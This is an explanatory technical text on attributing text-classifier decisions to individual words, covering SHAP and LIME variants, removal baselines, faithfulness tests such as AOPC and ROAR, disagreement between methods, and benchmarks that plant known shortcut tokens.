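Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a message, they add its words one at a time, record how much each word changes the output when it arrives, and average over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their SHAP method on the equivalent formula:

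attribution of word i = the sum, over all sets S without i, of |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [u(S with i) − u(S)]

Here |S| is the number of words in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words arrive before word i. The calculation for "free" is:

| Words already present | Change when "free" arrives | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1/3 |
| prize | 5 | 1/6 |
| meeting | 1 | 1/6 |
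| prize, meeting | 5 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 3. "Free" is added after "prize" in half of the orders and is credited with the 4 extra points in those, while "prize" is credited with them in the other half. Adding "meeting" always lowers the score by 2.

Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley values by three properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the output and its starting value, and a missing feature must get zero. If a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's attribution must not fall. Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three properties. With LIME's default weights, the coefficients for the toy filter sum to 6.2 instead of 4, so they lack the first property.

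Equal weights gave the same answer as Shapley values only because the toy filter has no interaction between more than two words. Suppose another filter adds 6 points when "free", "prize" and "claim" all occur. Shapley values give each word 2 points. A regression with equal weights gives each word 1.5 points, and the remaining 1.5 are not assigned to any word. Leave-one-out gives each word all 6 points.

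The same difference appears when the toy filter outputs the probability instead of the score, because the curve that converts scores into probabilities creates new interactions. Shapley values are then 0.45, 0.45 and −0.14, which add up to the rise of 0.76. Equal weights give 0.43, 0.43 and −0.16, which add up to 0.70. LIME normally explains the probability, so anyone comparing it with SHAP should first check that both use the same output.

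### Exact and approximate SHAP

A message with 30 different words has 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible copies. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 features, unless the classifier's structure allows a shortcut.

For a linear classifier with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is the average-based attribution that Rousseeuw uses. This attribution gives a message points for lacking "meeting", which LIME and other methods that only delete words can't do because they never add words.

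TreeSHAP is an exact method for classifiers made of decision trees. Its running time grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth, instead of doubling with each added feature. Its two versions handle missing features differently, and Sarpong and Commey warn that the two give different attributions when features are correlated.

KernelSHAP works with any classifier. It uses the same regression as LIME but with the following weight for a copy that keeps k of the d words:

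weight = (d − 1) / (C(d, k) × k × (d − k))

C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from d. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty message, so the linear model must match the classifier's output on both exactly. If every copy is included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In a 30-word message, the copies with one word have a combined weight of 1, as do those with 29 words, while the 155 million copies with 15 words have a combined weight of only 0.13. KernelSHAP therefore gives the most weight to nearly empty and nearly complete messages, while LIME gives the most weight only to nearly complete ones. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of copies. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer calls to the model than averaging over random orders to reach similar accuracy.

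Partition SHAP reduces the work by arranging the words in a tree of nested groups. It first divides the credit between large groups and then within each of them. The SHAP software guide *Exact explainer* calls the results Owen values, which come from applying the Shapley calculation repeatedly within groups. If the tree is balanced, the number of copies needed for an exact answer grows with the square of the number of words, according to SHAP's documentation of the partition method.

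The grouping can change the attributions. In the filter with the three-word rule, suppose "free" and "prize" form one group and "claim" another. The two groups split the 6 points equally, so "claim" gets 3 and the other two words get 1.5 each. Without grouping, each word would get 2. When the method reaches its limit on classifier calls, it may also give credit to a whole group without working out each word's share. SHAP's *Partition explainer* allows this for text, where a group is a continuous passage. A phrase with evenly coloured words may therefore be one that the method never divided.

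### What replaces a missing word

In a word-count filter, deleting a word sets its count to zero, which the filter handles all the time. A transformer is more sensitive to how the word is removed. Deleting "not" from "this is not a prize" changes the statement's meaning and moves the later words forward. Replacing the word with a mask token keeps the positions, but the classifier may never have learned what a mask means. One remedy in *Explaining by Removing* is to hide features during training, so that the classifier learns to treat the replacement as missing information.

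A language model can also fill the gap with a likely word. After "free", it might replace "prize" with "gift" or "trial", and the filter's score may barely change. The attribution for "prize" would then be small, because it measures the word's effect relative to its usual alternatives. Deletion is better for finding out whether the phrase mattered at all.

When words are correlated, the choice of replacement can give credit to a word that the filter ignores. Suppose "special" and "offers" always occur together, in 10 per cent of messages, and a filter adds 2 points for "special" and nothing for "offers". If the replacement for a missing word doesn't depend on the rest of the message, "special" gets 1.8 points and "offers" gets none. If it depends on the remaining words, each gets 0.9 points, because the presence of either word implies the other.

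Researchers disagree about which version is right. *Explaining by Removing* shows that only replacements that depend on the remaining words keep the outputs consistent with the laws of probability and the data distribution. Replacements that ignore the context produce messages that nobody would send, which also causes problems for evaluation. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless consider context-free replacements the natural choice for debugging. Their argument seems stronger for the owner of a filter, because deleting "offers" would have no effect on the decision.

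### Words, fragments and phrases

The unit of deletion affects how methods share credit, as well as how the explanation looks. Suppose a tokenizer splits "prize" into "pri" and "ze", and the toy filter recognises the word only when both fragments are present. Shapley values now split the interaction's 4 points equally among three units. "Prize" gets 3.67 points in total and "free" gets 2.33, instead of 3 each, although the filter's decisions haven't changed. Treating whole words as units avoids this problem. A web address should also normally be a single unit.

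Using larger units of text, such as sentences instead of words, reduces the number of classifier calls. An email with ten sentences has only 1,024 combinations of sentences, so exact Shapley values are practical to compute even for a fairly slow classifier. An analyst can then look at individual words in the sentences that affect the decision.

LIME deletes all repetitions of a word together, so it can't show that "account" was harmless in the greeting but suspicious next to a link. Some features also don't belong to any particular part of the text. Zhang and colleagues' filters use average word length, which changes a little with almost every deletion, so a word-based method spreads its effect over the whole message. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit. Their example is an image classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures as retro, which no patch of the picture can explain.

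### Samples, variance and cost

Sampling random orders gives Shapley estimates that are right on average but noisy. In the toy filter, "free" gets 1 point in half of the orders and 5 in the other half, so the standard error after m random orders is 2/√m. That is 0.2 points after 100 orders and 0.1 after 400. Pairing each order with its reverse removes the error here, because "free" comes before "prize" in one and after it in the other. With more complicated interactions, pairing doesn't remove all of the error.

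For a message with 30 different words, the methods need roughly the following numbers of calls:

| Method | Calls to the classifier | Random variation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 31 | none |
| Partition SHAP, balanced tree | on the order of 900 | none if it finishes |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | 2,900 | yes |
| LIME, default settings | 5,000 | yes |
| Exact Shapley values | 1.07 billion | none |

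The time each call takes varies even more. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, but explaining an image network took about 10 minutes. A simple way to choose the number of copies is to run the method several times on the same message and increase the number until the top words and their signs stay the same between runs. This doesn't reveal errors caused by the bandwidth or the method of removal, because those errors recur in every run.

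### Scoring interactions

An interaction score measures the joint effect of two words directly, instead of giving each word a share of it:

interaction of i and j = u(S with both) − u(S with i) − u(S with j) + u(S)

The interaction between "free" and "prize" is 4 − (−1) − (−1) + (−2) = 4 in an otherwise empty message. If "meeting" is present, it is still 2 − (−3) − (−3) + (−4) = 4. The interaction of "meeting" with either word is zero.

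In a real classifier, the result usually depends on which other words are present, so a method has to average over many sets S. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe, extends Shapley values to groups of words up to a size the user chooses. With a maximum size of two, it gives the toy filter's pair 4 points and the individual words 1, 1 and −2.

The same index divides the effect of larger interactions among pairs of words. In the filter with the three-word rule, it gives each of the three pairs 2 points, even though no pair has any effect without the third word. Computation is another limit, since a 30-word message has 435 pairs. Computing ordinary attributions first and then testing for interactions among the top few words is often more practical. Testing five words takes only 32 combinations, with the rest of the message left unchanged.

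### Classifiers that are prompted language models

Some filters are general language models instructed to decide whether a message is spam. The user can keep the instructions fixed and delete words only from the message, but must also choose which output to measure. If the token probabilities are available, the closest equivalent of a log-odds score is the log of the probability of answering "spam" minus the log of the probability of answering "legitimate". The verdict alone is much coarser, because most single deletions won't change it.

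Another option is to ask the model to write down a probability. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) did this with four open models and three financial prediction tasks, such as whether a company would go bankrupt. They put each case's features into a prompt and used the stated probability to compute SHAP values. The same method can be used on messages, but small effects will be missed if the model answers in round numbers. If the answers are also partly random, some of the measured changes will be noise.

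AlMarri and colleagues averaged over random orders because of the cost. They estimate the number of calls per case as:

number of orders × (number of features + 1) × number of background examples

Background examples supply the replacement values for missing features. With 4 orders, 21 features and 5 background examples, the formula gives 440 calls, compared with an estimated 2,205 for KernelSHAP. The difference may be smaller, because the rule for setting the number of orders is based on about 42 evaluations per order instead of 22, which would bring the total to 840. Four orders is also a small sample for a single case.

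Text with one fixed mask needs only one background example. Even so, if the calls ran one after another, LIME's default of 5,000 copies would take between 42 minutes and 7 hours per message at the speeds Roitman gives for generative models, and between 50 seconds and 6 minutes with a small specialised classifier.

Asking the model which features matter would take far less computation. AlMarri and colleagues asked four models whether each feature would have a positive, neutral or negative effect, and compared the answers with the direction of the SHAP values across 250 cases per task. Average agreement for the four models ranged from 25 to 50 per cent, or from 29 to 57 per cent when the model also gave a reason. Guessing among the three answers would score 33 per cent. However, the question was about a feature's effect on the prediction task in general, not on the model's own decisions. A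 model could correctly answer that high debts make bankruptcy more likely without using debt in its predictions. The result is a good reason not to use such answers as attributions, but weaker evidence about whether models can explain their own decisions.

### Predicting the attributions with PLEX

*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) avoids repeated calls to the classifier by training a second, smaller network to predict LIME or SHAP scores. The classifier processes the message once. The small network then transforms the classifier's final vectors for each word and for the special token that represents the whole message, and the similarity between the two is the word's attribution. The training data came from running LIME and SHAP on 400 sentences per class, which took about one hour for LIME and three for SHAP. Training the small network took about six more hours for each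 classifier.

After that, PLEX explained a short sentence in 0.52 seconds for the smaller classifiers, while LIME or SHAP took 5.67 seconds with only 256 copies. Rahulamathavan and colleagues report more than 92 per cent agreement with LIME and SHAP, but the detailed comparisons are mixed. On emotion classification, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word nearly 80 per cent of the time, but the overlap was 55 per cent for the top two words and about 50 per cent for the top three. On depression classification, PLEX and SHAP gave the same sign to more than 75 per cent of all words, and to 98 per cent of words with an absolute score of at least 0.05. Deleting the top words chosen by each method reduced the classifiers' accuracy by similar amounts.

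This is accurate enough to highlight the likely main cause of the decision in each of many messages, but not to rank several words within one message. PLEX also reproduces any mistakes LIME or SHAP made in its training data. It was presented as a method for large language models but tested only on fine-tuned versions of BERT and the closely related RoBERTa. Like the gradient methods, it needs access to the classifier's internal numbers. The owner of a spam filter would probably also have to retrain PLEX after each major update to the filter, because the small network learns from the internal numbers of one version.

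## Checking an explanation and comparing methods that disagree

Researchers can't check an explanation of a transformer against a short formula, as they can with the toy filter, so they usually delete the words that the explanation ranks highest and see how the classifier reacts. If R stands for those words and u(S) is again the output when only the words in S remain, the two standard measures are:

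comprehensiveness = u(D) − u(D without R)

sufficiency = u(D) − u(R)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after deleting R, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything except R, so lower is better.

Suppose an explanation of the three-word message puts "free" first. Deleting "free" lowers the spam probability from 0.88 to 0.05, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.83. Keeping only "free" lowers it to 0.27, which gives a poor sufficiency of 0.61. "Free" gets most of its effect from the combination with "prize", and both tests break that combination.

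The opposite happens with the restaurant classifier, which outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". In a review with all three words, "food" has a perfect sufficiency of 0 because it produces the same output on its own. But its comprehensiveness is also 0, because the other two words still produce a 1 when it is removed. Neither explanation is wrong. The results differ because "free" and "prize" have an effect only together, while "food" can be replaced by the other two words.

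### Perturbation curves

The result also depends on how many words R contains. With both "free" and "prize" in R, comprehensiveness is 0.86 and sufficiency is −0.10, a nearly ideal result. To avoid choosing a number, one can delete the words one after another and average the drops. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For a message of N words:

AOPC = (1/N) × the sum, for i from 1 to N, of [u(D) − u(D without the first i words in the ranking)]

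Deleting the highest-ranked words first gives the averaged version of comprehensiveness, and deleting the lowest-ranked first gives that of sufficiency. Han and colleagues' deletion tests of Contrast-CAT were of this kind. For the toy filter and the ranking "free", "prize", "meeting", the calculation is:

| Highest first: words deleted | Probability | Drop | Lowest first: words deleted | Probability | Drop |
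|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 0.05 | 0.83 | meeting | 0.98 | −0.10 |
| free, prize | 0.02 | 0.86 | meeting, prize | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| all three | 0.12 | 0.76 | all three | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Average | | 0.82 | | | 0.42 |

A sufficiency of 0.42 is the lowest that any ranking of these three words can get, even though it looks mediocre. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the best and worst possible values depend on the classifier as well as the explanation. They compare two linear models with four features, all equal to 1. One has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The exact attributions get a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, only because the second relies mainly on one feature.

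The same problem occurs with real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. A value of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared AOPC values across models.

Their remedy is to rescale each value between its limits:

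normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The toy ranking then gets 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency, the best possible values. A ranking that puts "meeting" between "free" and "prize" gets 0.79 for comprehensiveness.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the words, so Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders. Keeping five was enough on most of their datasets, and a text with 100 features took about a minute on a data-centre graphics processor. But they had to keep 1,000 for classifiers of news topics.

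Normalisation often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed which attribution method did best on a given model. Someone choosing between LIME and integrated gradients for one filter can therefore usually skip normalisation, but it matters when comparing explanations of an old filter with those of its replacement.

### Texts unlike the training data

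The main objection to deletion tests is that texts with missing words are unlike the classifier's training data. Suppose a transformer was trained on complete emails, and replacing any ten words with mask tokens lowers its spam probability from 0.9 to 0.5. Even a random ranking would then seem to pick out important words. Sarpong and Commey warn that this effect can account for all of an explanation's apparent faithfulness.

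Comparing the result with that of a random ranking helps, because random deletions also damage the text. But a method could still beat the random ranking by picking the words whose removal most disrupts the classifier, such as those that hold a sentence together. The objection is weaker for a word-count filter, although a message reduced to two words may still be unusual.

A more thorough check is to retrain the classifier on texts with features removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this procedure as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It removes the highest-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures that model's accuracy. Because the new model has trained on examples with gaps, a drop in accuracy can't come from unfamiliarity with them. In a test on artificial data with the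 informative features ranked last, accuracy stayed level until 75 per cent of the features were gone and the procedure began removing the informative ones.

ROAR has trouble with redundant features. If "special" and "offers" always occur together, removing "special" doesn't lower the retrained model's accuracy, because the model can learn to use "offers" instead. This makes a correct attribution for "special" look wrong. A recursive form of ROAR removes only a small share of the words, retrains, computes new attributions from the retrained model, and then removes the next share. Once the retrained model relies on "offers", the next round can find and remove that word too.

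Both forms have other limitations:

- **Cost.** The original study trained five models for each method and level of removal. With nine levels, comparing five attribution methods takes 225 training runs. This is easy for logistic regression but expensive for a transformer. The recursive form also has to run its rounds in sequence.
- **A different model.** *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, so it mostly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. The owner of a filter wants to know what the deployed model uses, which may be a shortcut that a retrained one can do without.
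- **Bias.** *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR persistently favours blurry attributions. The positions of the gaps can also give away the answer. If a method removes links from spam and greetings from legitimate mail, the new model can learn to recognise the classes by what is missing.

*Explaining by Removing* suggests another approach, which is to hide random words during the classifier's original training. This needs only one training run, and the test then applies to the model in use. But it must be done before deployment, and it produces a somewhat different classifier from ordinary training. Even a classifier that handles random gaps well may react oddly when an explanation removes all the strongest evidence at once. A language model could instead fill the gaps with likely words, but then its quality needs checking.

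Edin and colleagues' normalised curve doesn't address this objection. Its limits also come from masking words, so masking distorts them just as it distorts the values between them.

### Other checks

Deletion tests are also partly circular, because the single word with the best comprehensiveness is by definition the one that leave-one-out ranks first. Edin and colleagues cite the criticism that such tests may measure an attribution method's similarity to deletion rather than its faithfulness. Some alternatives contain contradictions. Sensitivity-n, for example, requires the attributions of any n features to add up to the change in output from removing them. If a filter flags messages that contain either of two words, and a message contains both, removing one changes nothing and removing both changes the output by 1. Each word would then need an attribution of 0, but their sum would have to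 be 1.

Two simple checks can rule out some bad methods. One replaces the model's weights with random numbers, and the other trains the model on shuffled labels. In both cases the attributions should change substantially, because the model no longer computes the same thing. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method popular for images, failed the first check. Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative.

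Faithfulness measures reportedly often correlate only weakly, so the method that ranks highest on one measure may rank last on another. One recommendation is to use several measures and report where they conflict. Planting a shortcut in a classifier avoids much of this difficulty because the right answer is then known in advance.

### How much the methods disagree

In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues compared LIME, integrated gradients, two SHAP variants and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network. They explained 500 texts from each of five datasets and measured agreement between methods with Kendall's tau. Kendall's tau is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

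The average was 0.43 for a recurrent network but only 0.11 for DistilBERT. Without ties, a tau of 0.11 means that two methods order about 56 per cent of word pairs the same way, when chance would give 50. The results for film reviews show the contrast:

| Methods compared | Recurrent network, short reviews | DistilBERT, short reviews | Recurrent network, long reviews | DistilBERT, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
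| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

A rank correlation over all the words can exaggerate how much methods disagree, because most words in a message matter little and their ranking is close to arbitrary. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) gives an example in which nearly every method highlighted the word "technically" in a review and the heat-maps looked similar, yet the average Kendall's tau was 0.01.

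Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 21 considered the top features the most critical information, so they also compared methods on those features alone. They applied six methods to a recurrent network that sorts news by topic and compared the top 11 words from each, a quarter of the average text. Two methods usually placed fewer than 10% of these words at exactly the same rank, compared with about 2% for random lists. The share of words that appeared in both lists at any rank was higher, reaching 61% for plain gradients and gradient times input, compared with about 25% for random lists.

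Overlap also depends on the length of the lists, and for any two rankings it reaches 100 per cent once the lists include the whole text. Rahulamathavan and colleagues saw the overlap between PLEX and LIME increase again beyond the top three words and interpreted this as a growing consensus, but the longer lists could also explain the increase.

Newer studies report similar levels of disagreement. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) applied five methods to DeBERTa in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* and compared each method's top 20 tokens. On average, two lists had 27 per cent of their distinct tokens in common, equivalent to eight or nine shared tokens out of 20. The lowest overlap was 3.6 per cent, between LIME and deletion on a text from a vague catch-all category. They conclude that methods agree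 more when the category is clear, but they explained only one text per category, so the difference could come from the particular texts. For text summarisation, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found rank correlations between 0.17 and 0.44.

Comparing attribution methods with one another doesn't show which of them, if any, is right. Neely and colleagues argue that several rankings can be equally faithful summaries of the same model, so they advise against using agreement to grade methods. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) provides some evidence that agreement is a poor test, using 116 internal features of the language model GPT-2. Three methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effects that the researchers measured by changing the features directly. Part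 of the gap may arise because the attributions explained a small classifier that reads these features, while the measured effects were on GPT-2's own choice between "wonderful" and "awful".

### Different definitions or sampling noise

Two methods can disagree because they define importance differently. For example, if a filter's score is the smaller of two word counts, integrated gradients gives all the credit to one word, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. Both results are exact, so more computation won't bring them closer.

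Methods can also disagree because one or both are noisy. In the toy filter, "free" and "prize" both have a Shapley value of 3, but an estimate from 100 random orders might be 3.2 for one and 2.8 for the other. Two runs of this method rank the words in opposite ways about 42 per cent of the time. A rank-based measure counts this as disagreement, even though the estimates are nearly the same.

Noise doesn't explain most of the published disagreement. Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing or used far more than previous work recommended. In Neely and colleagues' study, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT involved no random sampling and used the same padding baseline, but their agreement on short reviews was 0.87 for the recurrent network and 0.05 for DistilBERT. Integrated gradients can still be inaccurate when it uses too few steps,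 a particular risk with BERT-like models. Separating noise from other causes is harder in the medical study, because SHAP and LIME used a fixed number of altered copies, 1,000, for each long abstract.

Sarpong and Commey propose a procedure for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the log-odds score, and use the same units, such as whole words.
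2. Compare their baselines and what each method puts in place of a missing word.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that has a much larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier steps don't explain the difference.

For step 3, it also helps to run each method twice with different random seeds. If two runs of LIME share only six of their top ten words, an overlap of six between LIME and SHAP is little evidence that the methods themselves disagree.

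Retraining the filter can change the explanation too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no single ranking of strongly correlated features can order every pair, stay the same across equally good models, and be faithful to each of them. This is because those models may rank the features in opposite orders. If "special" and "offers" swap places in the ranking after a routine update, both explanations may be correct.

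### A theorem about what attributions can't answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some widely used methods can do no better than guessing when used to answer certain questions about a model. The theorem covers methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that are both complete (the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output) and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were explained alone.

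A filter with one feature, the number of digits in a message, shows the problem. Suppose a message has 20 digits, the baseline is a message with none, and there are two possible filters:

- In filter A, the score rises from 0 to 5 over the first 15 digits, then falls by 0.4 with each further digit.
- In filter B, the score stays at 0 for the first 15 digits, then rises by 0.6 with each further digit.

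Both filters give the message a score of 3, so completeness requires the attribution to be 3 for each. But removing one digit would raise the score in filter A and lower it in filter B, and an analyst can't tell from the attribution which would happen.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem generalises this example under two main assumptions. The feature must be able to vary over a range around its current value, with at least part of the baseline outside that range. The class of possible models must also include functions that behave in any chosen way near the message and take any shape elsewhere, as neural networks can. Then, for any local behaviour and any attribution, there is a model that has both. For any rule that uses only the attribution to distinguish two local behaviours, the guaranteed success rates for the two behaviours add up to at most 100 per cent, which is no better than flipping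 a coin.

A feature's attribution may not show how the score would respond to small changes in that feature near the current input. A positive attribution doesn't guarantee that a slight increase in the feature would raise the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that the feature has no effect on the score.

Attribution methods are still useful for several other questions. In the digits example, the attribution of 3 is the correct amount by which the score would fall if the message had no digits. Plain gradients correctly show the effect of a small enough change, and all the usual methods recover the behaviour of a linear filter. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that lack completeness, such as LIME and leave-one-out, though they may still be unreliable.

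The theorem is also limited when applied to words. Bilodeau and colleagues assume continuous features and say the result extends to discrete ones with more than a few distinct values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. Transformer embeddings are continuous, but few analysts want to know what happens when one of their values changes slightly. They usually ask what would happen without the word, and completeness doesn't guarantee an answer to that either. If a filter flags any message with at least one of two words, and a message contains both, Shapley values give each word half the credit, but deleting just one has no effect.

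The guarantee concerns the worst case over all possible models, so real classifiers might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. None of the datasets contained text, so we don't know how often the problem affects spam filters.

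An alternative is to define the question precisely and query the model many times. In one example, testing whether a model responds to small changes in ten features takes about 20,000 queries, with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms. Testing a single suspicious word may take only a few edited messages.

### What to report with an attribution

Whoever builds the model can also manipulate its explanations, so readers need to know how an attribution was made as well as what it shows. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist, which they present as a suggestion rather than an agreed standard. The entries below apply the checklist to the Shapley values of 3, 3 and −2 for the toy filter.

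| Item | Entry for the toy filter |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The toy filter's log-odds score for one message containing "free", "prize" and "meeting" |
| Features and display | Whole words, with signs, not rescaled |
| Baseline | An empty message, with a score of −2 |
| Meaning of a missing word | Deleted, with the other words unchanged |
| Path or sampling | Every possible order of the three words |
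| Guaranteed properties | The values add up to the 4-point difference in score, but need not equal the effects of deleting single words |
| Approximation and randomness | Exact, so no samples or seeds |
| Sanity check | With all the word and interaction weights set to zero, every attribution becomes zero |
| Faithfulness and stability | Comprehensiveness 0.82 and sufficiency 0.42 on the probability, both the best possible; "free" and "prize" keep their values if "meeting" is deleted |
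| Known failure modes | A single number per word hides the 4-point interaction |

A report on a transformer filter needs more detail. For integrated gradients, it should give the number of steps and the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in score between the message and the baseline. For LIME or sampled SHAP, it should give the number of altered copies of the message, the random seeds and how much the attributions vary between runs. It should also identify the version of the filter, because the attributions may no longer hold after retraining.

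## Choosing a method with planted shortcuts

One way to test attribution methods is to train a classifier to depend on particular words, then see which methods rank those words first. Bastings and colleagues developed a protocol for doing this with text in 2021 and revised it in 2022. The planted words serve as a known right answer for a classifier that has also learned a real task.

### The protocol

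The protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut that a real classifier might learn, such as a single word that gives away the class.
2. Add artificial examples to a real dataset. Each is a real text with special tokens inserted at random positions, and the tokens alone determine its label. Build a separate test set that contains only such examples.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and a control of the same design on the original data. Both should do about equally well on ordinary texts.
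4. Check that the first classifier depends on the planted tokens.
5. Compute attributions for the artificial test examples with every candidate method.
6. Measure how high each method ranks the planted tokens.

Bastings and colleagues enlarged each dataset by 20 per cent in this way. The planted tokens did not occur in the original texts, so no example contradicted the rule.

The whole argument depends on step 4. The label of an artificial example has nothing to do with the rest of its text, so a classifier that ignores the planted tokens should get only half of these examples right. The control models got 50 per cent right, while the models trained on mixed data got between 99.7 and 100 per cent. Only the planted tokens can explain the difference. The mixed-data models also learned the real task, since their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points or less.

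Bastings and colleagues used three types of shortcut, written here with the letters A, B and C for the planted tokens:

| Shortcut | Rule | Tokens to find |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | A means negative, B means positive | 1 |
| Token in context | A means negative and B means positive, but only if C is also present | 2 |
| Ordered pair | A before B means negative, B before A means positive | 2 |

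The two-token rules imitate a shortcut that other researchers had found in BERT classifiers of film reviews, which largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means nothing alone, and word order matters. For these rules, Bastings and colleagues also inserted a single planted token into some ordinary texts without changing their labels. Without these examples, the classifier might have treated every text with a strange token as a special case.

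They applied each shortcut to three datasets: SST2, which has short film-review texts of about 20 tokens; IMDB, with reviews about ten times as long; and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9 per cent of them toxic. They scored the methods with two measures:

- **Precision** is the share of planted tokens that appear in the top k places of the ranking, where k is the number of planted tokens.
- **Mean rank** is how far down the ranking one must go to find all of them, averaged over the texts.

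If a method ranks A first and C fortieth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 40. An analyst who reads only the top few words would see half of the rule.

### Results for BERT and a recurrent network

The results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from BERT and an LSTM, an older recurrent network. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets. LIME used 3,000 altered copies and replaced removed words with the unknown-word token. Integrated gradients used 1,000 steps, with a baseline of mask tokens for BERT and zeros for the LSTM.

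| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, L2 norm of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, L2 norm of the gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
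| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.79–0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

A ranking of attribution methods from one kind of model is not a safe guide to another. The gradient norm was the best method for BERT but usually the worst for the LSTM. On the LSTM's two-token shortcuts, its precision stayed near 0.5, the score a method gets if it always finds one token and misses the other. Gradient times input did poorly on BERT but found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry each token's numbers past the layers unchanged, but they didn't test this.

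Results also varied between shortcuts within one model. For the LSTM on long film reviews, the precision of gradient times input fell from 1.00 with the single-token shortcut to 0.35 with the token-in-context shortcut. Its mean rank with the token-in-context shortcut was 212, worse than the 161 for a random order. A likely reason is that the method often gave one of the shortcut's two tokens a negative value, which would put that token near the bottom of the list.

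Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Taking the mean of BERT's gradient instead of its norm reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues blame this setting for the poor results in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), where precision on single-token shortcuts was 12 to 13 per cent. For LIME on BERT, using 1,000 copies instead of 100 raised single-token precision on the Wikipedia comments from 0.67 to 0.98, and using 3,000 raised it to 1.00. Replacing words with the unknown-word token usually worked better than masking them, perhaps because the fine-tuning data contains unknown words but no masks.

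These numbers come from one training run per model, so small differences between methods mean little. The texts were in English and every task had two classes.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full protocol on newer encoders such as DeBERTa, or on large language models used as classifiers. Researchers have used the general idea, for example in the *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024), but the newer evidence for text classification is indirect.

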